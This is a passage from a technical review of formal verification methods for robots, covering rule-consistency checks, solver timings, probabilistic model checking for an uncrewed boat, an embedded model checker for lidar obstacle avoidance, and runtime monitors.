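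Qu and Veres conclude that they have solved the efficiency problem in robots' consistency checks, but their evidence doesn't support such a general claim. A better test would use rules from a working robot, with irregular links between variables, some clashes that are possible but unreachable, and some runs that take a long time to settle.

### When rules fire one at a time

A robot with little processing power might fire only one rule at a time, usually choosing at random among those whose conditions hold. The fast stability algorithm is then invalid. A state can have several successors even if no rules contradict each other, so a run that *can* reach a resting state may never do so.

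In the four-variable example, two of the rules are "if *b* and *d*, then not *c* and not *a*" and "if *b* and *c*, then not *d*". Both conditions hold in state 0111. If the second rule fires alone, the run goes to 0110 and stays there. If the first rule fires alone, the run goes through 0101, 0001 and 0011 back to 0111, where the program has to choose again. The backward search would start at 0110, work back to 0111 and eventually include the starting state, so the algorithm would report that the rule set is stable, even though a run that always fires the first rule alone at 0111 cycles forever.

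Such a run is very unlikely if the choice is random, so Qu and Veres suggest excluding it with strong fairness, which requires a rule to fire infinitely often if its condition holds infinitely often. Strong fairness doesn't exclude every cycle. In one of their examples, which has five variables, the run settles within three rounds if all the rules fire together. If they fire one at a time, the variable *e* may become false too early. The only rule that could end the cycle requires *e* to be true, so its condition never holds again and strong fairness doesn't force it to fire.

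A model checker for LTL can test stability under fairness, but protecting every rule this way requires a formula with one fairness condition per rule, or 704 for the largest test model. Qu and Veres also outline a method that adds the conditions gradually. It checks stability without any, looks in the resulting cycle for rules that the run passed over, adds conditions for those rules and checks again. They didn't implement it, and they expect it to slow down as the number of repetitions grows. The check would therefore be slowest on robots with the weakest processors, which have the most reason to fire rules singly.

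### Satisfiability solvers

A satisfiability solver looks for one assignment that makes a formula true, without building a graph of all such assignments. To find clashes, a program can build a formula with a separate copy of every variable for each round, and the solver can then check whether a clash is possible within, say, 100 rounds. For the largest test model, 100 rounds require 38,300 two-valued variables. If the solver finds no clash, that result covers only those 100 rounds, so this method suits rule sets known to settle quickly. Qu and Veres compared their algorithms only with CTL formulas, not with a solver.

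The closest solver timings for robots concern rules about acceptable behaviour. In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) studied social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules, which take the form "when this happens, do that within so many minutes, unless …". People with backgrounds in law, medicine, philosophy, engineering and other fields wrote 233 rules for nine systems, including an assistive-care system, a robot that helps people dress, and industrial robot arms that work beside people.

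Time limits allow kinds of conflict that Qu and Veres's rules can't express directly. As an artificial example, suppose one rule requires a care robot to open the curtains within 40 minutes of calling for support, and another forbids it to open them for 30 minutes after a user who is dressed asks it to. If the request comes ten minutes after the call, the ban covers all of the 30 minutes the robot has left to open the curtains. The two rules are compatible if there is no request or if it comes early enough.

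Feng and colleagues' tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the rules into a logical formula about events and their times. To check whether a rule always causes a conflict, it uses a solver to search for a sequence of events that triggers the rule and obeys the whole rule set. If none exists, the rule is faulty. Conflicts that arise only in some situations are harder to detect, because the tool has to find a situation from which every possible continuation breaks a rule. It therefore looks only for cases where one rule requires a response that other rules block. Every conflict it finds this way is real, but it can miss others.

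The rule sets contained between 15 and 39 rules, and the tool took between 20 and 46 seconds to analyse each one on a laptop with a 1.8 GHz Intel Core i7 processor. (The text of the paper gives 21 to 49 seconds.) Size was a poor guide to time, as it was for the ring models. These are the results for five of the nine systems:

| System | Rules | Time (s) | Situational conflicts found |
|---|---|---|---|
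| Forest-protection agent | 15 | 25.3 | 3 |
| Industrial robot arms | 20 | 25.3 | 0 |
| Health monitor | 29 | 46 | 0 |
| Dressing robot | 31 | 20.3 | 1 |
| Assistive-care system | 39 | 30 | 3 |

Feng and colleagues analysed rules with time limits, looked for redundant and missing rules as well as conflicts, and covered every situation, so these figures don't show that BDDs are thousands of times faster than solvers. They didn't time a check that starts from a robot's current situation, which could be much quicker. Their rule sets are more realistic than the rings, but participants wrote them for the study, so they aren't the decision logic that the systems run.

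Across the nine rule sets, the tool found 20 situational conflicts. Each involved only two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 measured quantities. People would have trouble finding such conflicts by reading the rules. The tool also found 38 cases that the participants accepted as genuine gaps, in which the system could obey every rule and still do something undesirable. Every rule set had at least one gap, including the three where the tool found no conflicts, so a fast consistency check would have passed some rules that permit harm.

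Later changes to the tool were mainly meant to help the people who read its results. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) removed irrelevant measurements from the tool's explanations and asked four practitioners to resolve problems using the old and new versions. All four were faster with the new one. The paper reports the practitioners' times but not the solver's. A robot that acts on counterexamples would probably benefit from the same filtering, because it has to decide which readings to retake.

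People have to resolve some rule conflicts before deployment because more sensing wouldn't settle them. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) discusses a conflict between a rule that requires a system to notify a caregiver and another that blocks the notification. It treats this as a trade-off between preventing harm and respecting the user's autonomy and privacy.

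### Answer-set solvers

Answer-set solvers accept general rules, such as "no two robots may be at the same place at the same time". Before solving, they usually replace each rule with all its instances, a step known as grounding. With 10 robots (45 pairs), 100 places and 50 time steps, that one rule has 225,000 instances. Grounding alone can therefore take longer than the deadline allows.

*Diminution* (2025) describes a way to reduce grounding time by restricting which objects the solver considers. On a desktop computer with an AMD Ryzen 5 9700X processor, this method cut grounding time from more than a minute to a few seconds in several test domains, including an automated warehouse. A few seconds is still far too long for a check before each action. The warehouse test is also a planning problem, so its timings are only a rough guide to how long a consistency check on similar rules would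 take.

### Applying rules without checking them

Published timings for fast rule-based robots often cover applying the rules, not checking them. In the trials in *A Semantic Autonomy Framework for VLM-Integrated Indoor Mobile Robots* (2026), fixed rules resolved 112 of 216 decisions, taking a median of 0.245 milliseconds and at most 0.960, excluding camera image capture. In that time, the program went from an instruction to a decision without testing whether its rules could contradict one another.

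De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, likewise apply SLEEC rules during operation, on an assistive robot in a rehabilitation scenario. They report a negligible effect on execution time with nine rules. If several of a rule's exceptions apply, the last one takes precedence. For example, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest, but if the user has done too few repetitions, it encourages them instead, and if it has already encouraged them, it asks how they are. This ordering stops a single rule from giving two opposite instructions, but it doesn't prevent conflicts between separate rules.

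Their system also lets people add and remove rules while it is in service, and each change could introduce a conflict that nobody checked for before deployment. A check after a rule change has a much looser deadline than one before every action, because the robot can keep its old rules until the check finishes. Even the 20 to 46 seconds that LEGOS-SLEEC takes might be acceptable.

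## Timing tests of checks that predict a plan's outcome

A consistency check needs only the robot's rules and beliefs. Predicting whether a plan will work also requires a model of the world outside the robot, including how likely each event is. For example, a survey boat whose rules never contradict one another may still run out of fuel because the weather turns bad.

Adding the environment makes the model much larger. Researchers often use a Markov chain, a transition system in which the probability of each step depends only on the current state. If an event becomes likely only after a delay, each state therefore has to include a counter for the delay. *Verification-driven design and programming of autonomous robots*, Izzo's doctoral thesis (2017), includes such a counter for a boat's belief that the sea is too rough. The belief is either true or false, but its counter runs from 0 to 10,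 so the belief needs up to 22 combinations of values instead of two.

### An agent language that fits a Markov chain

Izzo and colleagues designed their simplified agent, LISA, so that its decisions would fit such a model. Every action in LISA reports whether it succeeded, partly succeeded or failed, and the report becomes a belief, as sensor readings do. The beliefs at the end of a reasoning cycle therefore contain everything that determines the next cycle. First the program applies its rules and starts or ends plans, without randomness. Then new sensor readings and action reports arrive, with probabilities that the designer supplies. The researchers outline a proof that this process is a Markov chain if the readings and reports are independent of one another. They extend the proof to cases where other Markov chains, which may depend on each other, describe the environment and the human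 operator.

Izzo later narrowed this claim. A LISA program is a Markov chain only if every plan has its own trigger. If two plans share a trigger, the agent has to choose between them. A Markov chain can represent probabilities but not choices, so such a program needs a Markov decision process, which can represent both.

### A mission with two areas and one tank of fuel

Izzo and colleagues illustrate the method with an uncrewed boat that has to explore two areas, A and B, block by block. Exploring a block uses one unit of fuel in good weather and two in bad. Travelling to an area from the base, or from one area to the other, uses one unit. The boat may switch areas if the weather is bad where it is and good in the other area. It must return to base when it has one unit left.

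The boat's mission was written as a program for PRISM, a model checker for systems that involve chance. The boat starts with 15 units, and each of the two areas has a 10 percent chance of bad weather at each step. If each area has five blocks, exploring both areas takes 12 units in good weather.

PRISM calculates the probability of completing the mission from every state. For a state *s*, this is

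V(*s*) = Σ P(*s* → *s′*) × V(*s′*)

where the sum runs over the possible next states, and V is 1 if the mission is complete and 0 if it has failed. Suppose the boat has finished one area and has one block left in the other. With three units of fuel it can explore the block in any weather and still get home, so V is 1. With two units it needs good weather, so V is 0.9. If it has two blocks left and four units, good weather leads to the first of these states and bad weather to the second, which gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

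The boat chooses between continuing in A and moving to B by comparing the values of the states the two plans lead to. Izzo and colleagues also suggest using PRISM to disprove the claim that the mission can never succeed. PRISM returns the most probable successful run as its counterexample, and the boat takes the first action of that run. The two methods can select different plans. If one plan can succeed through a single run with a probability of 30 percent, and another through ten runs with a probability of 9 percent each, the counterexample comes from the first plan, although the second is three times as likely to succeed.

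Izzo and colleagues give no running times for this mission, but the model is small. The variables in their program allow at most 18,432 combinations of values, and a table with one probability for each would take less than 150 kilobytes. As long as the probabilities stay the same, the boat could carry this table and look up each decision without running a model checker.

The result also depends on the model being right, and the printed program contains a mistake. Its commands for exploring in bad weather apply only while the other area is unfinished. If the boat has finished one area and meets bad weather in the other, the program has no next step and the mission never ends. For a boat that reaches an untouched second area with eight units of fuel, the program gives a 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, probability of finishing. The rules in the paper's text give a probability of over 99 percent.

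The program also draws the weather in each area independently, which is a less obvious weakness. Both areas therefore have bad weather in only 1 percent of steps. If they were close enough to share the same weather, both would have bad weather in 10 percent of steps, and switching areas would never help. The proof allows for such links, but the designer has to know about them and include them.

### Building a model and checking it

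The thesis has timings for a different mission, in which a boat searches an area of sea for mines. The agent has ten plans and four beliefs that come from sensors, including rough seas and patches that the boat has missed. Izzo wrote one version as a Markov chain and another as a Markov decision process, and used PRISM to calculate the lowest probability of completing the mission within 100 steps. On a laptop with a 2.4 GHz dual-core processor, PRISM took 38.1 seconds to build the Markov chain, which has 157,072 states, and 2.05 seconds to check it. The Markov decision process has 270,268 states, but PRISM built it in the same time and checked it slightly faster, in 1.90 seconds.

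A boat travelling at 1 metre per second would cover 40 metres while PRISM built and checked either model. But the model can be built before the boat sets out, because PRISM can run new queries on an existing model, starting from the boat's current state. This cuts the delay to about 2 seconds.

Izzo proposes two ways to use the check during operation. The agent can use it to choose between plans with the same trigger, but must postpone the choice if the check doesn't finish within one reasoning cycle. The check can also run in the background, where it has more time, to update beliefs such as expected fuel use. He reports only preliminary testing of either use and warns that more plans, or longer ones, could make the check too slow.

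Izzo chose some of the inputs arbitrarily to demonstrate the method, so the resulting probabilities, such as about 64 percent for completing the mission, are not forecasts. The check was still useful for finding errors. It calculated a 67 percent probability of conflicting beliefs within 100 steps, which Izzo took as a sign of a fault in the agent's logic.

### Checking the agent program itself

PRISM checks a translation of the agent program. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) uses a model checker that runs the program itself and explores every path it could take. The model leaves out the physical world. Whenever the program requests sensor readings, the checker tries every combination from a list of possible readings. It can prove that the program never holds the belief that something bad is happening, but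 not that nothing bad ever happens.

Any facts about the world enter the proof as explicit assumptions. For example, Dennis and colleagues proved that a rescue robot searching a grid of nine squares eventually visits every square if it never sees a person. To conclude that it will find a person who is in the grid, they had to assume that its sensors and motors work and that the person stays still.

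They also checked a program that moves a satellite into formation and responds to broken thrusters. The table compares their times, on a 2.8 GHz dual-core laptop, with those for the mine search:

| Model | States | Total time | Time per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine search, Markov chain | 157,072 | 40.2 s | 0.26 ms |
| Mine search, Markov decision process | 270,268 | 40.0 s | 0.15 ms |
| Satellite, no thruster can fail | 33 | 10 s | 303 ms |
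| Satellite, one thruster can fail | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s | 152 ms |
| Satellite, any of three can fail | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s | 284 ms |

The satellite checks took roughly a thousand times as long per state, probably mainly because the checker has to run the agent program to find each new state, whereas PRISM works from a compact description. The programs and properties also differ. Dennis and colleagues note that checking time didn't rise consistently with the number of states, because some states required much more logical reasoning than others.

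None of these checks is fast enough to run between two actions, but the satellite checks found problems that simulation and physical tests had missed. For instance, the program had no plan for a report of a newly broken thruster if the report arrived after the program had aborted a manoeuvre.

### Building a small model for one decision

A robot can use a much smaller model if it builds one only for the decision it currently faces. *FormIDEAble* (Lestingi, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2026) describes a rescue robot that finds a fallen person during an evacuation. The robot can ask a nearby survivor to help, though the survivor may refuse, or it can call one of the few first responders. Other software estimates how likely the survivor is to agree, based on signs that people see themselves as part of the same group.

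The robot puts this estimate into a priced timed Markov decision process, which adds clocks and costs to the choices and chances. A tool named UPPAAL Stratego then computes a strategy, meaning a rule that selects an action from the current state and the elapsed time. The strategy has to solve

minimise E[cost] subject to P(◇*G* ∧ cost ≤ *B*) ≥ *p*

Here *G* is the required outcome, such as the person receiving help, and *B* is a limit on time or on calls to first responders. The best strategy is the one with the lowest expected cost among those that achieve *G* within *B* with a probability of at least *p*.

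On a computer with an Apple M3 processor, this took less than 0.15 seconds on average when the model included one person and less than 0.5 seconds with up to two people. The largest cases, with five survivors and five victims, averaged about 2.25 seconds. These times exclude perception, which Lestingi and colleagues leave to other parts of the robot. Even the fastest time is longer than the 100-millisecond deadline Chandler and colleagues set for avoiding obstacles, but a robot standing beside a fallen person can usually wait two seconds.

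The strategies optimise only what the designer asks for. When one survivor could help one of two victims and the only requirement was to complete a rescue, the tool found quicker rescues but didn't consistently improve the chance of saving a child first. Once the designers made this a requirement, the chance rose substantially and rescues took slightly longer.

Lestingi and colleagues describe the strategies as safe by construction, under the assumptions in the model. They tested those assumptions in a separate evacuation simulator, without people or physical robots. With the stricter of two time limits and varying numbers of evacuees and first responders, about 7 percent of the predictions that help would arrive in time were wrong, compared with 1 percent with the looser limit.

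### Estimating a probability from simulated runs

UPPAAL Stratego estimates the probability of meeting a requirement by statistical model checking, which uses simulation instead of searching every state. The program simulates many runs of the model and reports the share that satisfy the property. If the runs are independent, a standard result known as Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of runs that is always enough:

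*N* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. For an error of 0.01 at 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and *N* is 18,445.

The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so a model with 10⁹⁸ states needs no more runs than a model with a hundred. Each run may take longer, though, because larger models often need more steps per run and more calculation at each step. A single processor core would have to average 5.4 microseconds per run to complete 18,445 runs within 100 milliseconds. Several cores can share the work, since no run depends on another. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many runs.

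Simulation can easily miss rare failures. A failure that occurs in one run out of 100,000 has an 83 percent chance of not appearing in any of the 18,445 runs. If no run fails, an engineer can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 6,000. A robot that makes one decision per second makes 6,000 decisions in less than two hours.

*AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) applies statistical model checking to robots before deployment. The tool translates models of ROS 2 programs and the robot's behaviour tree. ROS 2 is a widely used framework for robot software. A behaviour tree arranges conditions and tasks in branches, which the robot works through repeatedly to decide what to do.

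In a case study by Henkel and colleagues, an assembly robot has to start a recovery routine if a block falls from its gripper. The model has 14 state machines, and the check takes less than a second on a laptop processor. The first check gave a probability of 0.499 that the robot would respond correctly. The simulated runs showed that the robot looked for a fallen block only before it started to move the block, and in the model the block fell half the time. Henkel and colleagues changed the tree so that the robot kept looking during the move, and the check then gave a probability of 1. With the error of 0.01 and confidence of 95 percent that they used, this result means the probability is very likely at least 0.99, which is a weaker claim than their conclusion that the robot now works as expected.

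Henkel and colleagues also compared their tool with BehaVerify, which checks behaviour trees by searching all the states. They tested both on a robot that travels to random goals on a square grid. BehaVerify was faster on grids up to 110 squares wide. It was slower on larger grids because its running time grew exponentially with the grid's width, while their tool's simulation time grew linearly. They attribute their tool's slower times on small grids to its more detailed model of communication between programs. For a robot with a small model, an exhaustive search may therefore be faster and more reliable.

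### What a smaller model can get wrong

Every way of making a prediction cheaper can introduce an error, and some of these errors make a plan look safer than it is.

Leaving out variables can hide differences between situations. In the two-area mission, a designer might drop the weather and assume that every block takes the average of 1.1 units. Exploring both areas would then always take 13 units. The boat has 14 to use if it keeps one for the trip home, so the smaller model predicts certain success. In the full model, a boat that never switches areas early fails if three or more of the ten blocks have bad weather, which happens about 7 percent of the time. A cautious designer could instead assume that each block may take either one or two units, without assigning probabilities. The check would then never miss a possible failure, but it would reject every plan for exploring both areas, because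 ten blocks in bad weather would take 22 units.

Shortening the look-ahead leaves out whatever happens after the last step, which can only lower the predicted probability of reaching a state. A short look-ahead can therefore underestimate both the chance of reaching a goal and the chance of running into danger. In the mine search, for example, the 67 percent chance of conflicting beliefs covers only the first 100 steps and could be higher over a longer mission.

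If the model has no environment and accepts every possible reading, a check of the program's decisions may raise false alarms about situations that never occur, but it won't miss a bad decision as long as the list of readings is complete. Keeping the list complete can be impractical. For one property of the satellite, Dennis and colleagues allowed only one thruster to fail, because adding the conditions for the other two made the model too large, so their proof doesn't cover failures of those two. Such a proof also doesn't cover what happens if a belief is false, for example if a sensor wrongly reports that the satellite is in position.

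Sampling leaves the model unchanged but can miss rare runs. In a Markov decision process, the simulator also has to make the choices, and if it makes them at random, it may hardly ever produce the sequence that leads to the worst outcome. Izzo avoided this by having PRISM calculate the lowest probability over all possible choices, which requires the full set of states.

### Reusing earlier results

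Incremental verification reuses some of the earlier results when only part of a model changes between two checks. The two-area mission is a simple case because every decision to explore or travel uses fuel, and the boat can never return to an earlier state. A program can therefore calculate the probabilities in a single backward pass, starting with the states that have the least fuel. If a new forecast raises the chance of bad weather in area B, the program needs to recalculate only the states where B is unfinished. The values for the other states stay the same because only the weather in A still matters there.

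If a model has loops, the program can first group all the states that can reach one another. A change within one group can affect only that group and any group that leads to it.

Reusing the model may save the most time, since building it took about 95 percent of the total time in the mine search. If new information changes the probabilities but not which steps are possible, a program could keep the states and steps and replace only the probabilities. A new plan would add states and steps, so the program would have to rebuild at least part of the model.

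Reuse mostly reduces the average delay. A change that affects the end of every run, such as a new estimate of the fuel needed to get home, can alter almost every value, so engineers still have to allow time for a full recalculation.

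## Trials with a model checker on a physical robot

Pagojus, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation and Model Checking for Close to Realtime Overtaking Planning*, used SPIN to plan overtaking manoeuvres for a simulated car on a busy rural road. Their program wrote the car's sensor readings into a template for a SPIN model, and SPIN then checked the claim that the car never overtakes. If a safe overtake was possible, SPIN returned a run of the model that disproved the claim, and the car used this run as its plan. The car drove at least 40 kilometres on average, with 214 overtakes, before it had a collision.

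In this system, the check took 20 milliseconds, but compiling and message passing added about 3 seconds. Each new set of readings produced a new model, which SPIN had to compile before it could search.

In *Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, Chandler, Miller and colleagues (2023) solved this problem by writing a small model checker into a robot's C++ program. The program contains the model's states and steps from the start, so nothing needs compiling during operation. A new lidar scan changes only the labels that mark which states are safe. They also dropped the SPIN model's division of the road into 21-metre segments, which would be too coarse for a crowded street.

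Their robot has two driven wheels, a 360-degree lidar and a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer with a 1.2 GHz processor. In 2025, Chandler and colleagues used it to test a later version of the method more thoroughly.

### Eight possible plans

The robot normally drives straight ahead and watches a zone in front of it. When a lidar point appears in that zone, the robot makes a plan but keeps driving until the obstacle enters a second, nearer zone. It then carries out the plan, or stops if it doesn't have one.

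The time available for planning is therefore the time the robot takes to drive from one zone to the other, which depends on its speed. The 100-millisecond deadline comes from research on driverless cars, where some engineers consider even that delay too long.

Each of the model's 15 states is a position and heading that the robot could reach by turning 90 degrees or driving straight. The model allows eight plans:

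- Turn left or right and drive on (two plans with two steps).
- Turn twice in the same direction and drive back (two plans with three steps).
- Turn left or right, drive up to the next obstacle, turn either way and drive on (four plans with four steps).

The program labels a state *horizon* if the robot could drive on from there with no known obstacle in its way. It labels a state *safe* if it is a horizon state, if the robot has room to turn there, or if the robot can reach it by driving sideways for more than a minimum distance. The property that the model checker tests is

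¬(*safe* U (*safe* ∧ *horizon*))

where U means "until". In words, no run stays safe until the way is clear. This is an LTL property, so it has to hold on every run, and one run that does stay safe until the way is clear is enough to disprove it. The search returns such a run as a counterexample, and the robot uses its steps as the plan.

If the property holds, none of the eight plans is safe. The robot might still have a way out that the model doesn't include, such as a turn of 45 degrees.

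### A two-step plan and a four-step plan

Suppose the robot is driving towards a wall, with a second wall close by on its right and open floor on its left. It plans as follows:

1. The program shifts all the lidar points towards the robot, so that they show the scene as it will be when the robot has to turn.
2. It collects the points that lie in a strip to the left of the robot and those in a strip to the right. Each strip is wide enough for the robot to drive along.
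3. The left strip is empty, so the program labels the state at the end of it *horizon*. The right strip contains points from the second wall, so the state on that side doesn't get the label.
4. The search starts from the robot's future position and finds a safe run through the left turn to the horizon state. The plan is to turn left and drive on.

A four-step plan needs more preparation. In one of the 2023 trials, the robot approached a cul-de-sac and found obstacles in both strips but at least half a metre of free space on each side, so it didn't have to turn back. The program then examined four more regions, ahead of and behind the place where the robot would have to stop on each side. Both regions on the left contained obstacles and both on the right were clear.

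The state at the end of the right strip was safe, since the robot could drive that far, but it wasn't a horizon state. The "until" in the property allows a run to pass through such a state on its way to a clear one. Two plans qualified, and the search returned the one in which the robot turns right, drives up to the next obstacle, turns right again and drives on. Chandler and colleagues measured 9.22 milliseconds for the whole procedure, including sorting the lidar points. A version of the robot that could plan only one step ahead also got out, but only by chance and after driving into the cul-de-sac.

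### The cul-de-sac and the playground

In 2025, Chandler and colleagues compared the model checker with a simple reactive controller, which responds to each obstacle with a single turn and doesn't consider what comes next. They placed the robot in a cul-de-sac at three starting positions and ran each method 15 times from each position. They filmed the runs and measured how far the robot travelled before it got out.

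The paths were significantly shorter with the model checker. The reported test statistic implies that, if we picked one run of each method at random, the model checker's path would be shorter about 88 percent of the time.

The reactive controller had three collisions, each in a different run, and the model checker had none. This is weak evidence of a difference. If both methods were equally likely to collide, all three collisions would still happen in the reactive controller's runs about one time in eight. With no collisions in 45 runs, the model checker's true collision rate could be as high as 6 percent. The researchers counted collisions by ear, so they may have missed quiet ones.

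In the second trial, the robot drove around a walled playground containing a cul-de-sac and one free-standing object. Each method had two five-minute runs. With the reactive controller, the robot collided six times and was stuck in the cul-de-sac for 89 seconds in one run and 79 seconds in the other. With the model checker, it had no collisions. In one of those runs, it approached the cul-de-sac three times and turned away each time, which took 12 seconds in all.

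The planning times were as follows:

| Trial | Sample | Mean (ms) | Maximum (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cul-de-sac | 45 runs | 10.1 | 18.76 |
| Playground, two-step plans | 42 plans | 6.6 | 14.09 |
| Playground, three-step plans | 32 plans | 7.56 | 12.15 |
| Playground, four-step plans | 18 plans | 11.49 | 21.62 |

All of these times are well within the deadline. Every plan in the cul-de-sac had two steps according to the paper's results section, but three according to its summary. The discrepancy may come from the 2023 paper, which didn't count the final stretch of driving as a step and so treated turning back as a two-step plan. Whichever count is right, planning took longer in the cul-de-sac than for plans of the same length in the playground, and Chandler and colleagues don't explain why.

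They estimate that the model checker used at most 372 bytes of memory, out of a few megabytes for the whole program. Chandler's doctoral thesis, *Model Checking for Trustworthy Reasoning in Autonomous Driving* (2025), gives 2.9 kilobytes for what appear to be the same trials. Both figures are tiny for a computer with a gigabyte of memory.

### Where the time goes

Four-step plans took almost 5 milliseconds longer on average than two-step plans. The search can't explain much of this difference, because in the worst case it visits all 15 states for either kind of plan. To prepare for a two-step or three-step plan, the program shifts the lidar points and goes through them twice, once for each strip. For a four-step plan, it goes through them four more times. Chandler and colleagues think this extra lidar sorting probably causes most of the difference, though they didn't time the sorting and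 the search separately.

If they are right, a smaller model or a faster search algorithm would save very little time. Searching 15 states should take far less than a millisecond on this processor. Sorting the points into all six regions in a single pass would probably help more. Using fewer points would also save time, but the robot might then miss thin obstacles such as chair legs.

A faster lidar would shorten the total delay even more. Chandler and colleagues also tried their method on a second robot, whose lidar scans ten times a second instead of five. This cuts the longest wait for a new scan from 200 milliseconds to 100, and this reduction is more than four times the longest planning time they recorded.

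The search also contributes little to the decision. Before it begins, the program works out from the lidar points which final states are clear, and the search only has to find a route to one of them. With eight possible plans, a short list of if-then rules could do the same. The trials therefore show the benefit of planning several steps ahead, but not that model checking does this better than other planning methods. Chandler acknowledges in the thesis that a comparison with established planners would have strengthened the results. One advantage of the model checker is that its safety requirement is an explicit formula, which an engineer can read and which can help explain why the robot chose a plan.

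### Assumptions and traps

The method assumes that obstacles don't move, that errors in the lidar readings stay within a known limit, and that the robot turns accurately enough. A moving obstacle could disrupt a plan that was safe when the robot made it. In a four-step plan, for example, the robot makes its second turn when something enters the nearer zone. If a person stepped in front of the robot, it would turn too early and drive through an area the program hadn't checked for this plan. The program also assumes that the way the robot came is still clear when it turns back, so it doesn't check the lidar points behind the robot.

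In one of nine runs, the second robot avoided something that wasn't there because its lidar had reported a few "ghost" points, possibly due to dust or a software fault. Chandler and colleagues suggest ignoring points that don't appear in two scans in a row. They say this would add at most 10 milliseconds of delay, but a lidar that scans ten times a second takes 100 milliseconds to produce the next scan. On the first robot, the delay would be 200 milliseconds.

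They also informally prove two properties. The first is that the robot can't get stuck in a corner by alternating left and right turns. No plan contains a left turn directly followed by a right turn, or the reverse, and every plan ends with driving straight, so two plans in a row can't produce that sequence either.

The robot could still get trapped in other ways, such as driving in a loop by always turning the same way or going back and forth between two parallel walls. In the playground, it once needed three turn-back plans in a row to leave the cul-de-sac. Each plan starts from a new scan and the program keeps no record of earlier plans, so it cannot detect that it is repeating itself. Every plan can therefore pass the check while the robot makes no progress, much as an unstable rule set never reaches a stable conclusion.

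The second proof shows that no obstacle can enter a safety zone around the robot while it drives straight. It holds only if the nearer zone is as wide as the safety zone and deep enough to cover the distance the robot travels in one control step of about 200 milliseconds. The tested robot had a narrower nearer zone so that the robot could fit through tight gaps. The proof therefore doesn't apply to that robot. An obstacle could have passed the edge of the nearer zone unnoticed, and the robot's tail could have hit it during a turn.

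The planning times have no proven maximum either. Deriving one would be hard because the robot runs Linux, which in its usual configuration doesn't guarantee when a program will get the processor. The times would also change on other hardware. Chandler and colleagues mention the Perseverance Mars rover, which has a 133 MHz processor, as a reason to develop methods that need little computing power. Scaling by clock speed alone, the longest planning time would be about 195 milliseconds on such a processor, though a slow rover could probably wait that long.

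### Planning a route to a goal

The robot in these trials only avoids obstacles and has no destination. For the thesis, Chandler extended the method so that the robot could drive around an obstacle to a marked goal area. The program makes a short plan, simulates where it would take the robot, and plans again from there until the plan reaches the goal. One version could repeat this as often as necessary, while another stopped after five rounds, so its plan stayed incomplete until the robot got closer to the goal.

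Chandler compared the two versions with a simpler planner over 90 runs, 30 for each method. These were the results:

| Method | Runs that reached the goal | Collisions | Mean time (ms) | Maximum time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler planner | 13 of 30 | 14 | – | – |
| Model checker, no limit | 30 of 30 | 0 | 57.4 | 120.3 |
| Model checker, five rounds | 30 of 30 | 0 | 35.5 | 83.7 |

The thesis concludes from the mean times that both versions of the model checker meet the 100-millisecond deadline. But only the version with a limit met it every time. Its shorter look-ahead didn't make the robot's paths significantly longer on this course, though a course with more than one obstacle might give a different result.

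Planning also took several times as long as in the earlier trials. The program probably has to sort the lidar points again for every situation it simulates, so the number of rounds affects the delay much more than the number of states does.

The success rate is impressive, but Chandler tested only one layout and its mirror image, and thinks the method is unlikely to work well in cluttered surroundings. The robot estimated its position from its own movements, and the errors grew as it drove. Chandler and colleagues call what appears to be the same extension "brittle and prone to failure" and recommend starting afresh.

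### Other planning times

Few physical robots have used a model checker to plan while they were moving. Chandler and colleagues mention one other possible case, a robot that explores partly known surroundings. It relied on an external motion-capture system to build its map, and they report no planning time for it.

They do quote planning times of 0.04 to 6.99 seconds for a system that steers flexible needles with UPPAAL Stratego. Some of these plans would meet a deadline of 100 milliseconds and others would miss it by a wide margin. Another program they cite took 49 milliseconds on a laptop to ensure that a simulated robot would be at rest if a collision occurred, but it didn't plan a route.

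A car in traffic would need far more than eight possible plans, so its model could become too large to search in time. In *Specification-Compliant Reachability Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles Using On-the-Fly Model Checking*, Lercher and Althoff propose narrowing the search before the car plans its motion. Their algorithm calculates which states the car could reach while obeying traffic rules written in LTL, and uses model checking during the calculation to discard many states that break the rules. It splits the remaining set of states only when necessary to decide whether the car obeys a rule. The result may include states the car can't reach, so the motion planner still has to find a route the car can drive.

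## Monitors and shields in working systems

Chandler and colleagues kept their model to 15 states so that a robot could search it before each manoeuvre. A monitor is a small program that reads events as they happen, such as sensor readings, messages and commands, and checks them against a stated property without searching a model. Engineers call this runtime verification, and some of its tools have run on aircraft. A shield permits only actions that an earlier computation found safe. It does need a model, but engineers can do most of the work before deployment.

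### One stored bit

Suppose a robot must not enter a room unless someone has given permission since the last reset. The monitor only has to remember one bit, which is 1 if there has been permission since the last reset and 0 if not. The bit starts at 0. Permission sets it to 1 and a reset sets it to 0. An entry leaves it unchanged, but breaks the property if the bit is 0. Here is the update over five events:

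| Event | Bit before | Bit after | Property broken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | 0 | 1 | No |
| Entry | 1 | 1 | No |
| Permission | 1 | 1 | No |
| Reset | 1 | 0 | No |
| Entry | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The bit contains everything about the past that can affect a later verdict, so the monitor doesn't need to store the list of events. It handles each event with a comparison and at most one assignment, however long the robot has been running. This work would be the same whether the robot's decision logic had ten rules or ten thousand, because the monitor doesn't read that logic. A more complicated property needs more stored bits and more work per event.

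*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, explains that in most logics it is far easier to check whether one run obeys a property, as a monitor does, than to check every possible run, as a model checker does. A monitor also works without a model of the robot, so it can check a learned policy or a plan written by a language model. But its verdict covers only the run it has observed, not what the robot would have done if, for example, a reset had come a moment earlier.

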